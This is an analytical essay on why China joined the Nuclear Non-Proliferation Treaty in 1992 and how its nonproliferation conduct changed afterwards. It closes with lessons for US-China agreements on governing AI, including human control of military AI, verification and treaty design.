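Li's announcement evidently impressed few members of Congress. The final bill still found that China had not shown it was willing to act responsibly in controlling proliferation, and the House passed it 409 to 21. The Senate passed it 59 to 39 on 25 February 1992 (Holden 1992, *Senate Passes China MFN Bill, but It Is Not Veto-Proof*).

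Accession was more useful to Bush. He vetoed the bill on 2 March, a week before China joined. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval*, Bush (1992) listed China's agreement to accede "by April" among the "clear achievements" of his policy of engagement. Chinese leaders had good reason to help a president who was protecting their trade, and the timing is consistent with that motive. Two days after China deposited its papers in London, the House voted 357 to 61 to override the veto, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 468* (1992). The Senate sustained the veto on 18 March, the day after the second deposit, in Washington, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 332* (1992).

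The Senate voted 60 to 38 to override the veto, six votes short of two-thirds. Since 59 senators had supported the bill in February, China's accession can hardly have changed many minds. The timing may also be a coincidence, because China had promised in November to join by about the end of March.

The evidence that Chinese leaders responded to the MFN threat is better for later in 1992. Medeiros reports that they cancelled the sale of a small reactor to Iran just before a close vote in Congress that September. American officials said at the time that China would make the cancellation permanent if it kept its trade status without conditions. No published source records a similar link between MFN status and the decision to join the NPT.

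### Baker in Beijing

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in October that China had sought a visit from Secretary of State James Baker for about a year, and that Baker had pointedly visited Mongolia twice without stopping in Beijing. Chinese officials wanted the visit as a sign that relations were returning to normal, but the Americans wanted changes in arms exports and human rights first. James Lilley, who had recently been Bush's ambassador in Beijing, called the Chinese "desperate" and said they were "scared to death" of losing their ties with the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

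Baker arrived in China on 15 November 1991. Congressional sources had told The Christian Science Monitor (*Baker to Test Bush's China Policy*) that persuading China to sign the NPT, or to curb its sales of medium-range missiles, would vindicate the president's policy. *Baker Sees Gains From China Visit* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports the results of the visit.

| What the Americans wanted | What the Chinese offered | Condition or limit |
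|---|---|---|
| Entry into the NPT | Approval by the end of 1991 and accession within another three months | None reported |
| Limits on missile exports | To observe the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, for the M-9 and M-11 | The United States must lift the sanctions of June 1991 |
| Answers about some 800 political prisoners | Some details on each | No releases and no Red Cross visits |
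| Freedom for dissidents to leave | Exit visas | Not for anyone facing criminal charges |

What the Chinese asked for in return depended on how much they would lose by agreeing to each American request. Missile exports earned money for the aerospace industry, so in return for limiting them the Chinese asked for an end to the sanctions, and at one point for American support in joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade accord. They asked for nothing in return for joining the NPT. They refused to discuss human rights properly until the last day of the talks. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Even Baker Couldn't Get Very Far* (1991) described them telling Baker that they had been doing things their way for 4,000 years.

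These refusals suggest that isolation put only limited pressure on China's leaders. Western governments had imposed the sanctions because of the killings and the arrests, so freeing prisoners would have done more to end them than joining a nuclear treaty. Chinese leaders evidently thought that yielding to foreigners over dissent would endanger the party's hold on power, and they preferred to live with the remaining sanctions. The treaty was easier to offer because their own specialists thought China would give up almost nothing by joining.

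Isolation may still have had an effect, since a government that badly wanted to improve its relations would also begin with the easiest concessions. But the pressure seems to have worked only where Chinese officials already saw little reason to resist.

Baker got dates for China's entry, and the Chinese kept to them. Without his visit, officials could have taken longer over the legal work. But he came too late to influence the decision to join, which Li had announced in August.

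An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders showed no willingness to make concessions to the United States when Assistant Secretary of State Richard Solomon visited Beijing in July. The official thought they softened only after the attempted coup in Moscow failed in August. If the official was right about July, it is odd that Li promised to join the treaty only weeks later, before the coup. Chinese leaders may have been saving the news for Kaifu, or they may not have considered it a concession to Washington.

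### How much did American pressure do?

Medeiros argues in his dissertation that American policy did more than any other single factor to change China's conduct on proliferation between 1980 and 2001. He describes incentives, such as reactors, satellite launches and better political relations, and disincentives, such as sanctions and public criticism. In a few cases, he argues, China would probably not have changed at all without American intervention. More often, American policy sped up or extended a change that had already begun in China.

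Medeiros also argues that American pressure worked best when Chinese leaders had accepted the norm in question, the government could control its exporters, and its other foreign interests did not interfere. Missile sales were harder to restrain because few Chinese officials believed there was a norm against them and the industry depended on the income. He adds that American policy could backfire, as when plans for missile defence turned Chinese officials against further arms control.

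He makes an exception to his thesis for the NPT, writing in a footnote that China's decision to join "had little to do with specific US policies". He attributes it to Chinese views of arms control trends, of international support for the treaty, and of its value to China's security. This is in tension with his claim that isolation was the proximate cause, since the United States had done much to create that isolation. Both can be true if he means that Chinese leaders wanted better relations with everyone, and that nobody had made accession a condition. That is roughly what the record shows, though "little" seems to understate US influence on the timetable, which Baker obtained. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* includes accession among China's responses to "U.S. and other pressures", without separating the decision from its timing.

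The evidence for isolation as a motive is also thin. Medeiros criticizes earlier scholars who relied on this explanation because they used few sources and no Chinese ones, and he calls most of their arguments "little more than hypotheses". His own interviews with Chinese officials provide a good deal of information about the internal debate, but he cites no interview or Chinese document for what senior leaders wanted after Tiananmen.

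### Would China have joined anyway?

Isolation after Tiananmen can't have started China's move towards the treaty. By February 1989, months before the killings in June, Chinese specialists were already debating membership and China had taken several smaller steps towards joining.

Isolation also doesn't fit the later dates neatly. China was most isolated in the second half of 1989 and early 1990, when joining the treaty would have been a conspicuous way to improve its image, but it waited until August 1991 to announce that it would join. By then European officials were visiting and Japan was lending it money. The threat to trade fits the date better, since the debate over China's MFN status "reached a zenith" in the Congress of 1991 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*. But France had announced in June 1991 that it would join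 the treaty, so the MFN debate was not the only new pressure that summer.

France is also the closest case to a control. It had refused to join for as long as China had and changed its position at almost the same time, though it faced no sanctions and was not trying to repair its reputation after a massacre. Whatever France's motives were, its decision shows that a nuclear power could have sufficient reason to join in 1991 without being isolated.

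If the demonstrations of 1989 had ended peacefully, the superpowers would still have cut their arsenals, and France would still have joined the treaty, leaving China as the last of the five nuclear powers outside it. Zhao Ziyang, who had made the 1984 pledge, might have remained party leader, a post he lost for opposing the crackdown. Relations with Washington would have been better, so the Americans might have pressed less, but Chinese officials might also have found the treaty easier to accept. China would still have faced a deadline, because only parties to the treaty could vote on its extension at the 1995 conference. It would most likely have joined before then, perhaps a year or two later than it did.

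## What did joining cost China, and did its conduct change?

Chinese specialists had argued since the late 1980s that membership would have no drawbacks for China. If they were right, self-interest might be enough to explain the accession, since a government needs little persuading to accept a benefit without giving anything up. That explanation depends on how much the treaty added to China's existing promises and on what China got in return.

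### What the treaty added

| Subject | China's position before 9 March 1992 | China's duty as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Help towards a bomb | A public promise, since 1984, not to give any | A legal ban, which also covers help to states outside the treaty |
| Nuclear exports | Safeguards as a matter of policy, with older contracts exempt | Safeguards by law, whatever the date of the contract |
| Inspectors in China | Access to some civilian plants, which China chose itself | No further duty |
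| Size of the arsenal and nuclear tests | No limit | No limit |
| Nuclear disarmament | No duty | To negotiate in good faith |
| Changing its mind | At any time | On three months' notice, with a statement of reasons |

Accession mostly made existing Chinese policy legally binding. This made little difference if China was already keeping its promises, but it mattered if China was still helping Pakistan's weapons program, to which Medeiros says it gave "direct and extensive assistance" in the early 1980s. China could break a treaty in secret as easily as a promise, but if other governments found out, they could now accuse it of violating international law.

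By 1991 China would have given up less than before by ending any help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, because Pakistan already had most of what it needed. It very probably had a Chinese bomb design, and its own plant was enriching uranium. In October 1990 President Bush could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which ended most American aid. No published Chinese document shows that China's leaders reasoned this way, but losing the option to help Pakistan is the one large disadvantage of membership that clearly shrank between the early 1980s and 1991.

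The duty to negotiate on disarmament was entirely new to China. It must have seemed a small burden in 1992, when Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals and China's accession statement had asked them to go much further before China did anything. The article that imposes this duty has since become the one American officials cite when they criticize China.

### What membership brought

Joining added little to China's legal status, because China already met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. As a party, however, it could vote at the 1995 conference and veto amendments. Joining also gave China an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, since each new nuclear power would make its own status less exclusive.

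The treaty also helped to keep Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony for an American commission on security relations with China, describes a fear in Beijing that a North Korean bomb would lead South Korea and Japan to build their own. But South Korea had joined in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and both had to keep their promises whether or not China was a member, so China already had most of this benefit before it joined. Membership added the right to complain about them as a fellow member, which China still uses. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control told the treaty's members that they should "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons" (Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). This would hardly have been convincing if China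 had still been calling the treaty a fraud.

The commercial reward for accession came late. China had bought French reactors for Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, in the 1980s, before joining the treaty, so nuclear trade did not generally require membership. But China could not buy American reactors until six years after accession. Yuan attributes the American certification to China's issuing regulations on nuclear exports and joining the Zangger Committee in 1997. The committee is a group of NPT members that keeps a list of equipment they may export only under safeguards. Only treaty members could join it, so accession was a step towards American reactors but did not secure them.

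### If it was cheap, why did it take 24 years?

Zhang (2015), in *From Opponent to Proponent*, objects to treating China's change as a single event. Zhang divides the years since 1963 into four smaller shifts, finds a different motive behind each, and concludes that "rational concerns" drove China's decisions throughout. The division is useful because the motive for the 1984 pledges need not explain the 1992 accession. But "rational concerns" is a very broad category. A government that joins a treaty to escape sanctions or avoid looking irresponsible is also acting rationally. If those motives count, the argument excludes little except a change of belief that went against China's interests, and hardly anyone claims this happened.

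Anyone making a narrower version of the argument has to explain why China waited 24 years to join. The treaty's text did not change between 1968 and 1992, so if membership was always useful and required little of China, its leaders went without the benefits until 1992.

The treaty's text stayed the same, but the consequences of joining changed. In 1968, joining would have hurt China's standing in the Third World, and from the mid-1970s it would have put China's help to Pakistan at risk. In the early 1980s, the United States was satisfied with promises. By 1991, China's quarrel with the Soviet Union was over, Pakistan needed less help, and the United States wanted more than promises.

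This account fits the dates fairly well, but with hindsight one can find some cost to explain almost any year in which China stayed out. The period after 1987 is harder to explain this way, because specialists were by then telling their superiors that joining would cost nothing. If cost alone had decided the matter, China would have joined in about 1988, but the leadership waited three years or more.

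China probably waited because joining, though it required little, also offered little. China was already enjoying the treaty's main benefit, a non-nuclear Japan, and in 1988 nobody was pressing it to join. By the summer of 1991, the change was mostly in what China could gain. France's decision to join had left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers outside the treaty, members of the U.S. Congress were threatening its trade, and the vote on extending the treaty was four years away. China's interests can explain why its leaders met so little resistance at home when they decided to join, but explaining the timing also requires considering reputation and American pressure.

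### Three episodes after 1992

China's later conduct is also evidence of its motives. If officials had come to believe in non-proliferation, their restraint should have held even when nobody was offering a reward. If they were bargaining, restraint should have followed American offers and threats. If the government could not control its exporters, forbidden sales should have continued whatever the leadership wanted.

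Medeiros divides China's path into five steps: accepting the principle of non-proliferation, joining treaties, complying with them, writing the commitments into domestic law, and supporting international efforts. Joining comes before compliance in this scheme, and the record after 1992 suggests that events roughly followed that order.

In September 1992, shortly before a close vote in Congress on China's trade status, China dropped the sale of a small research reactor to Iran. The treaty did not require the cancellation, since Iran was a member, had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and had a right to buy reactors for peaceful use. The episode is therefore good evidence that China was bargaining. A government that feared an Iranian bomb would have had little reason to tie the cancellation to tariffs, and in the same month China agreed in outline to sell Iran much larger power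 reactors.

China later gave up its remaining reactor deals with Iran. Yuan links this to the 1997 and 1998 summits between President Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, when Beijing wanted a good atmosphere and was trying to bring its nuclear agreement with the United States into force. Medeiros found that Chinese officials treated some of their promises to the United States as political commitments that depended on the state of relations with Washington. On that view, the United States had to keep offering China something in return for its restraint towards Iran.

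In February 1996, four years after China joined the treaty, American newspapers reported that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory that ran Pakistan's enrichment program. The magnets fit into the bearings of centrifuges, and the plant that was to use them had no safeguards. If Chinese officials approved the sale knowing this, it is hard to reconcile with either Article I or Article III.

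Yuan says analysts often cite the sale as a case of inadequate government oversight. There is good evidence for this view. The magnets were worth only about $70,000, a small sum to risk a crisis with Washington over, and China had no regulations on nuclear exports when the company sold them. China issued such regulations in September 1997, five and a half years after joining the treaty.

But the seller belonged to China's national nuclear corporation, whose managers must have known what the laboratory at Kahuta did, since Chinese scientists had visited it in the 1980s. The American administration also had a reason to accept the explanation, because finding that the Chinese government had deliberately helped Pakistan could have forced it to cut off financing for American exports to China. Weak control is the most likely explanation, though someone in the nuclear industry may have known about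 the sale and seen no reason to stop it.

In the settlement, the Clinton administration decided not to impose sanctions, and in return China publicly promised on 11 May 1996 not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. This promise affected Chinese exporters more than accession did. In May 1997 the government told its agencies to apply the nuclear export policy strictly, and regulations issued that September adopted the same control list as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not joined. In June 1998 China added rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. American pressure produced the promise, but the regulations gave Chinese officials a legal basis for stopping exports by their own companies.

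Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few, mostly dual-use, and under safeguards. Twenty years earlier Chinese companies had been exporting nuclear equipment and materials without safeguards to Latin America, Africa and South Asia. Missile exports changed much less. Yuan writes that China kept sending missile components to Pakistan and Iran, because it had made only bilateral promises about missile exports and its missile industry had more to lose than its nuclear industry.

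China's later supply of civilian reactors to Pakistan led to a different kind of dispute, about which rules applied. The NPT requires safeguards on the nuclear goods that a member supplies. China's promise of May 1996 was somewhat stricter, ruling out any help to a plant without safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter still. Since 1992 it has told its members not to sell reactors to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, which Pakistan does not do.

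China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It told the other members that it was already committed to building a second power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and the group's rules allowed contracts signed before a member joined. In 2010 it became clear that Chinese companies would build a third and a fourth reactor there. Beijing maintained that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered these too. American officials answered that China had not mentioned them in 2004 and needed an exemption from the group. China never asked for one, and the reactors began producing electricity in 2016 and 2017. The American objection carried less weight because Washington had persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008.

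Weak control does not explain these reactors, since Chinese state companies built them openly over several years with Chinese loans. Bargaining does not explain them either, because China made no concession and apparently sought none. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so China was keeping its treaty obligations and its 1996 promise. Yuan had already suggested in 2001 that Beijing saw its reactor sales to Pakistan and Iran as legitimate trade, which the treaties allowed. This supports a limited kind of belief, in which Chinese officials accepted the treaty's rules as binding but did not accept other exporters' stricter standard when it interfered with sales to an ally.

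### China's position in 2026

China now publicly defends the treaty. In its proposals for the April and May 2026 review conference, it called the treaty the "cornerstone" of the non-proliferation system and an "indispensable part" of international security since the Second World War (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document*, 2026).

Much of the paper repeated positions from China's 1992 accession statement. China again asked the nuclear powers to agree to a treaty against using nuclear weapons first, make a binding promise not to use them against states that have none, and bring home the weapons they had stationed abroad. It again wanted the states with the largest arsenals to disarm first. The paper added complaints about the American strikes on Iranian nuclear plants that were under safeguards, the plan by Australia, Britain and the United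 States to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Japan's stock of nuclear material.

Two of the requests seem inconsistent with China's own record. China asked nuclear-weapon states not to transfer weapons-grade material to other states for military purposes. The request was aimed at the submarine plan, but A. Q. Khan says China made such a transfer to Pakistan. China also called on every state outside the treaty to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Read literally, that includes Pakistan, where China has built reactors without insisting on these conditions. In his speech to the conference, Sun addressed the demand to Israel by name and did not mention Pakistan.

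This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft to the members because he saw that they would not all accept it. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), an important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it.

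China helped to weaken the draft before it failed, though it did not cause the failure. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the first draft's language on no first use and its criticism of states that were modernizing and expanding their arsenals. China thus lost a proposal it had been making since 1964 and escaped a criticism that would have applied to it. By 2026 China was among the nuclear powers using the treaty to protect their own position, as *People's Daily* had accused them of doing in 1968.

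### Does China's buildup break Article VI?

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*. They think perhaps 34 were deployed with operational forces and the rest were in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400, as reported in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

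China does not publish the size of its stockpile, so outside estimates depend on some guesswork. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can reach the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assuming that China has already made up to 160 for its new missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require China to add warheads several times faster than it did in 2025. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. Still, the stockpile is clearly growing. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that China is the only one of the treaty's five nuclear powers whose arsenal is growing significantly, although the other four are increasing theirs too.

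American officials argue that this growth is incompatible with Article VI. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told the conference that China's expansion was "mysterious and opaque, and even reckless" and could be read as an attempt to drive an arms race. He said that Article VI obliges all nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith on arms control and disarmament (Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). The Washington Times (2026) had reported a similar argument in February, when China was refusing to join talks with the United States and Russia. Yeaw also accused China of carrying out nuclear tests with an explosive yield, which China denies. The NPT does not ban nuclear tests, which are the subject of a different treaty.

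China replies that it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" that its security requires and will not enter an arms race. In its national report to the conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the country's arsenal as "nowhere near" those of the United States and Russia and called it unfair and unrealistic to expect three-way disarmament talks at this stage. The ministry said that all the nuclear powers should negotiate together "when conditions are ripe". Sun, more bluntly, called the American proposal for multilateral talks an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said that China had "no interest" in it.

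China has the better legal case on the number of warheads, because Article VI sets no ceiling. The growth of its arsenal is harder to defend politically, because the article refers to ending the arms race at an early date. China's claim to a "minimum level" does not help much, since it has never said what that level is and the claim therefore cannot be tested against the size of its arsenal. Its government has barely acknowledged the three large fields of missile silos that satellites have photographed. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control gave only a limited explanation for the buildup, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

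The refusal to negotiate is the weaker part of China's position. Article VI makes no exception for members with smaller arsenals. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the article requires states to conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as hold them. China can answer that it has offered negotiations of its own, since it gave the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty on no first use in January 1994 and repeated the idea in 2026. But such a treaty would restrict the use of nuclear weapons without reducing their number. China's condition for joining disarmament talks has also become harder to justify. In 1992 it asked the largest nuclear powers to cut their stocks drastically before the others joined in. The United States has since reduced its stockpile by about four-fifths, but China still considers that conditions are not yet right.

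The United States is poorly placed to accuse China or to demand that it accept limits on its much smaller arsenal, because Washington has let the last limits on its own arsenal lapse. New START, its treaty with Russia limiting long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Washington had not taken up a Russian offer to keep observing the limits for another year.

China turned down three-way talks with the United States and Russia in April 2026, but softened its position in November. After a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin announced that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. The wording commits China to discuss how to prevent accidents and stop other states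 from getting the bomb, which it has favoured for decades, but does not mention reducing its own arsenal.

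## What does the case suggest for agreements on AI?

Trump and Xi also discussed artificial intelligence in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Some people who want firmer commitments on AI look to the NPT as a model.

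### The NPT as a model

Writers on AI have mostly been interested in how the treaty works, and less in how states came to join it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT, along with the convention against chemical weapons, among the strongest precedents for AI rules that inspectors could enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, notes that the NPT left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA, and suggests doing the same for AI. A journalist's article in China-US Focus, *The Imperative of a US-China Accord on AI* (2023), had already cited the NPT in arguing for an accord between the two leading AI powers.

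*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports several objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, including that private companies have a prominent role in AI and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 supposedly united them. The objection about companies is strong. The contrast with Hiroshima is weaker, because in 1963 Beijing was still arguing that more socialist countries should have the bomb. The NPT entered into force even though China did not agree that proliferation was dangerous.

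Other writers use China's record to judge whether it would be a reliable partner on AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, describes American and Chinese goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. It sees a consistent history of evasion by China, and expects AI rules of the kind China proposes to handicap the United States more than China. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but opposes signing anything, because an agreement can help a side that breaks it at the expense of one that keeps it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, is more hopeful. It cites China's support for an international AI institution under the United Nations and its signature on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which called for international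 cooperation on AI's risks.

The nuclear record supports both sides. China very probably gave Pakistan a bomb design, but twenty years later it had brought its nuclear exports under safeguards. The history of its accession suggests more specific lessons. The writers above draw only one of these, the need for verification, and the rest are inferences from that history.

### What China wants now

China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Fudan University (2026). Premier Li Qiang told delegates that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, as The Star's *China warns of AI ‘monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025) reported. That November, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the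 New Era* (2025), a white paper that objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules" that blocs of countries write for new technologies. The same paper says that China built its own bomb partly to "break the existing nuclear monopoly".

Chinese officials used much the same words against the NPT, but the complaint is fairer now because American-led restrictions keep China from buying some of the most advanced technology.

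China also now has an international AI organization to offer other countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries soon followed, and most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The United States is not a member. The ministry's summary says that the organization will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but it doesn't mention inspectors or limits on what members may build.

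Xi himself opened the following year's Shanghai conference, the day after the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that he said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, and that he objected to the "overstretching" of national security.

China's talks with the United States are narrower. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the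 two sides would also share methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less than this. Bessent described an understanding about military decisions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither VOA nor The Straits Times mentions a separate session of the dialogue in its account of the summit.

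The United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports three days before the leaders met. In Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

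### Who writes the rules?

The NPT is weak evidence that a government planning an AI treaty should invite every major power to help write it. Sha Zukang gave China's exclusion from the drafting as a reason for refusing the NPT, but China eventually joined without any change to the text. By then it had also joined treaties on outer space and biological weapons that other countries had drafted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence. China took part in the negotiations in Geneva and became an original party. By China's own count, in the State Council Information Office's white paper, it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. In the 1980s, it had refused American requests for far milder inspections.

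China has been involved in AI from the start, so it can't object, as it did in 1968, that others made the rules before it arrived. But its involvement doesn't guarantee that it will sign an agreement. China took part in international talks on the responsible use of military AI but, like the United States, declined to join the resulting declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

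If members of the Shanghai organization start to write standards for AI, American officials could also ask, as Sha did, why they should join something that others designed.

### Do small promises lead to larger ones?

Zhao Ziyang made his pledge in 1984, eight years before China accepted the matching legal duty. The smaller steps that followed let Chinese specialists argue that joining the treaty would add almost nothing. This suggests that a modest AI promise, such as keeping humans in charge of major military operations, can be worth having even if it is not binding.

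There is already some movement on that subject. Around the time of Xi's 2023 meeting with President Joe Biden, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged that China would not yet commit to keeping autonomous systems out of the command of its nuclear weapons. Three years later, Bessent described a much broader understanding, if his account is right.

Zhao's promise was firmer than this one, however, because it was in print and American officials could quote it back to the Chinese. If a Chinese or American commander lets an AI system choose targets, it's not clear what text anyone would quote. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" operations, and the first phrase covers much more than the second.

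Zhao also promised to do part of what an existing treaty, the NPT, required. Officials who wanted more from China could ask it to join that treaty. No comparable AI treaty exists, so a government that keeps its small promises has no obvious treaty to join next.

Promises can also delay treaty membership. In the 1980s Washington accepted China's assurances instead of insisting that it join the treaty, and Chinese help to Pakistan continued on a smaller scale. R Street fears that talks will gradually lead to binding constraints. Talks with China did, but so slowly that it seems at least as reasonable to worry that talks will replace constraints.

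### What can specialists do?

Chinese diplomats, officers and weapons scientists had already built a case for the NPT by the time their leaders had a political reason to join it. Something similar could happen with AI. China founded an AI safety institute in 2025, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that existing safety institutions could supply the technical staff for the incident channel. Sharing testing methods would give staff at these institutions a practical reason to meet.

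It is less clear that meetings would change what specialists believe. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a study from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls efforts to change how the other side thinks about security "unproductive". This fits the nuclear case fairly well, since American and Chinese analysts still thought differently about security after decades of conferences. But specialists can tell their ministers that a treaty would be useful without sharing the other side's outlook.

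The bigger difference between the two cases is in what specialists can truthfully say. Those who favoured the NPT argued that China would give up nothing by joining, and apart from the help to Pakistan they were nearly right. A Chinese scientist could probably say the same about an incident channel, but not about a limit on the most advanced AI, which his government considers important to its economy and its army. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists the growing competition between the two countries' AI companies among the obstacles to cooperation. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for those companies, whereas China's weapons scientists in 1988 all worked for the state.

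### Could an AI treaty offer China a privileged place?

The NPT's cut-off date let China keep its nuclear weapons. That must have made joining easier in 1991, since China would have been very unlikely to join a treaty that required it to disarm. An AI agreement might therefore give the leading countries a special status if they accept a duty not to spread dangerous technology.

No public, datable event like a nuclear explosion separates AI powers from other countries. Governments could choose a threshold, such as the amount of computing power that a country's developers have used to train a model. But computing power does not measure what a model can do, and countries just below the threshold would hurry to cross it before the cut-off date. The arrangement would also create the kind of exclusive club that Li Qiang and Xi have criticized, though Beijing denounced the nuclear club for two decades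 before joining it.

The NPT also left China free to build more warheads. It fixed the list of nuclear powers but did not limit their arsenals, so China did not have to stay far behind the superpowers. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up. China might accept an AI agreement that gave it a privileged place and left it free to catch up, but would probably refuse one that fixed it in second place.

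The more ambitious AI proposals would restrict the leading countries too, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would bind everyone. Such restrictions resemble a limit on existing nuclear arsenals (vertical proliferation) more than a ban on new countries acquiring weapons (horizontal proliferation). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats the NPT and the American–Soviet agreements limiting arsenals as different types of treaty with different inspection systems.

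China's record gives little reason to expect it to accept limits on its own arsenal. It still says that the larger powers must cut theirs first, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 it refused to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). The accession of 1992 is therefore better evidence that China would agree to keep dangerous AI from others than that it would limit its own.

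### Who would check?

Joining the NPT did not guarantee that a government would comply with it, as Iraq's secret enrichment and the Chinese sale of ring magnets to Pakistan showed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which covers a wider set of agreements, argues that members were able to break the Biological Weapons Convention because it had no formal verification system, and that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres.

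Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would in one respect, because they count uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and impossible to duplicate, while anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy them. But the chips and data centres that run the largest models are physical, so inspectors could count those. *Governing dual-use technologies* also mentions hardware that would alert an international authority when it detected unauthorized code.

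The NPT is no precedent for inspecting China's most important facilities, because it never required China to open its weapons plants. An agreement that limited the leading AI countries would require inspections of the places that matter most to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is again the better precedent, since 508 of the 701 inspections that China reports took place at civilian industrial sites.

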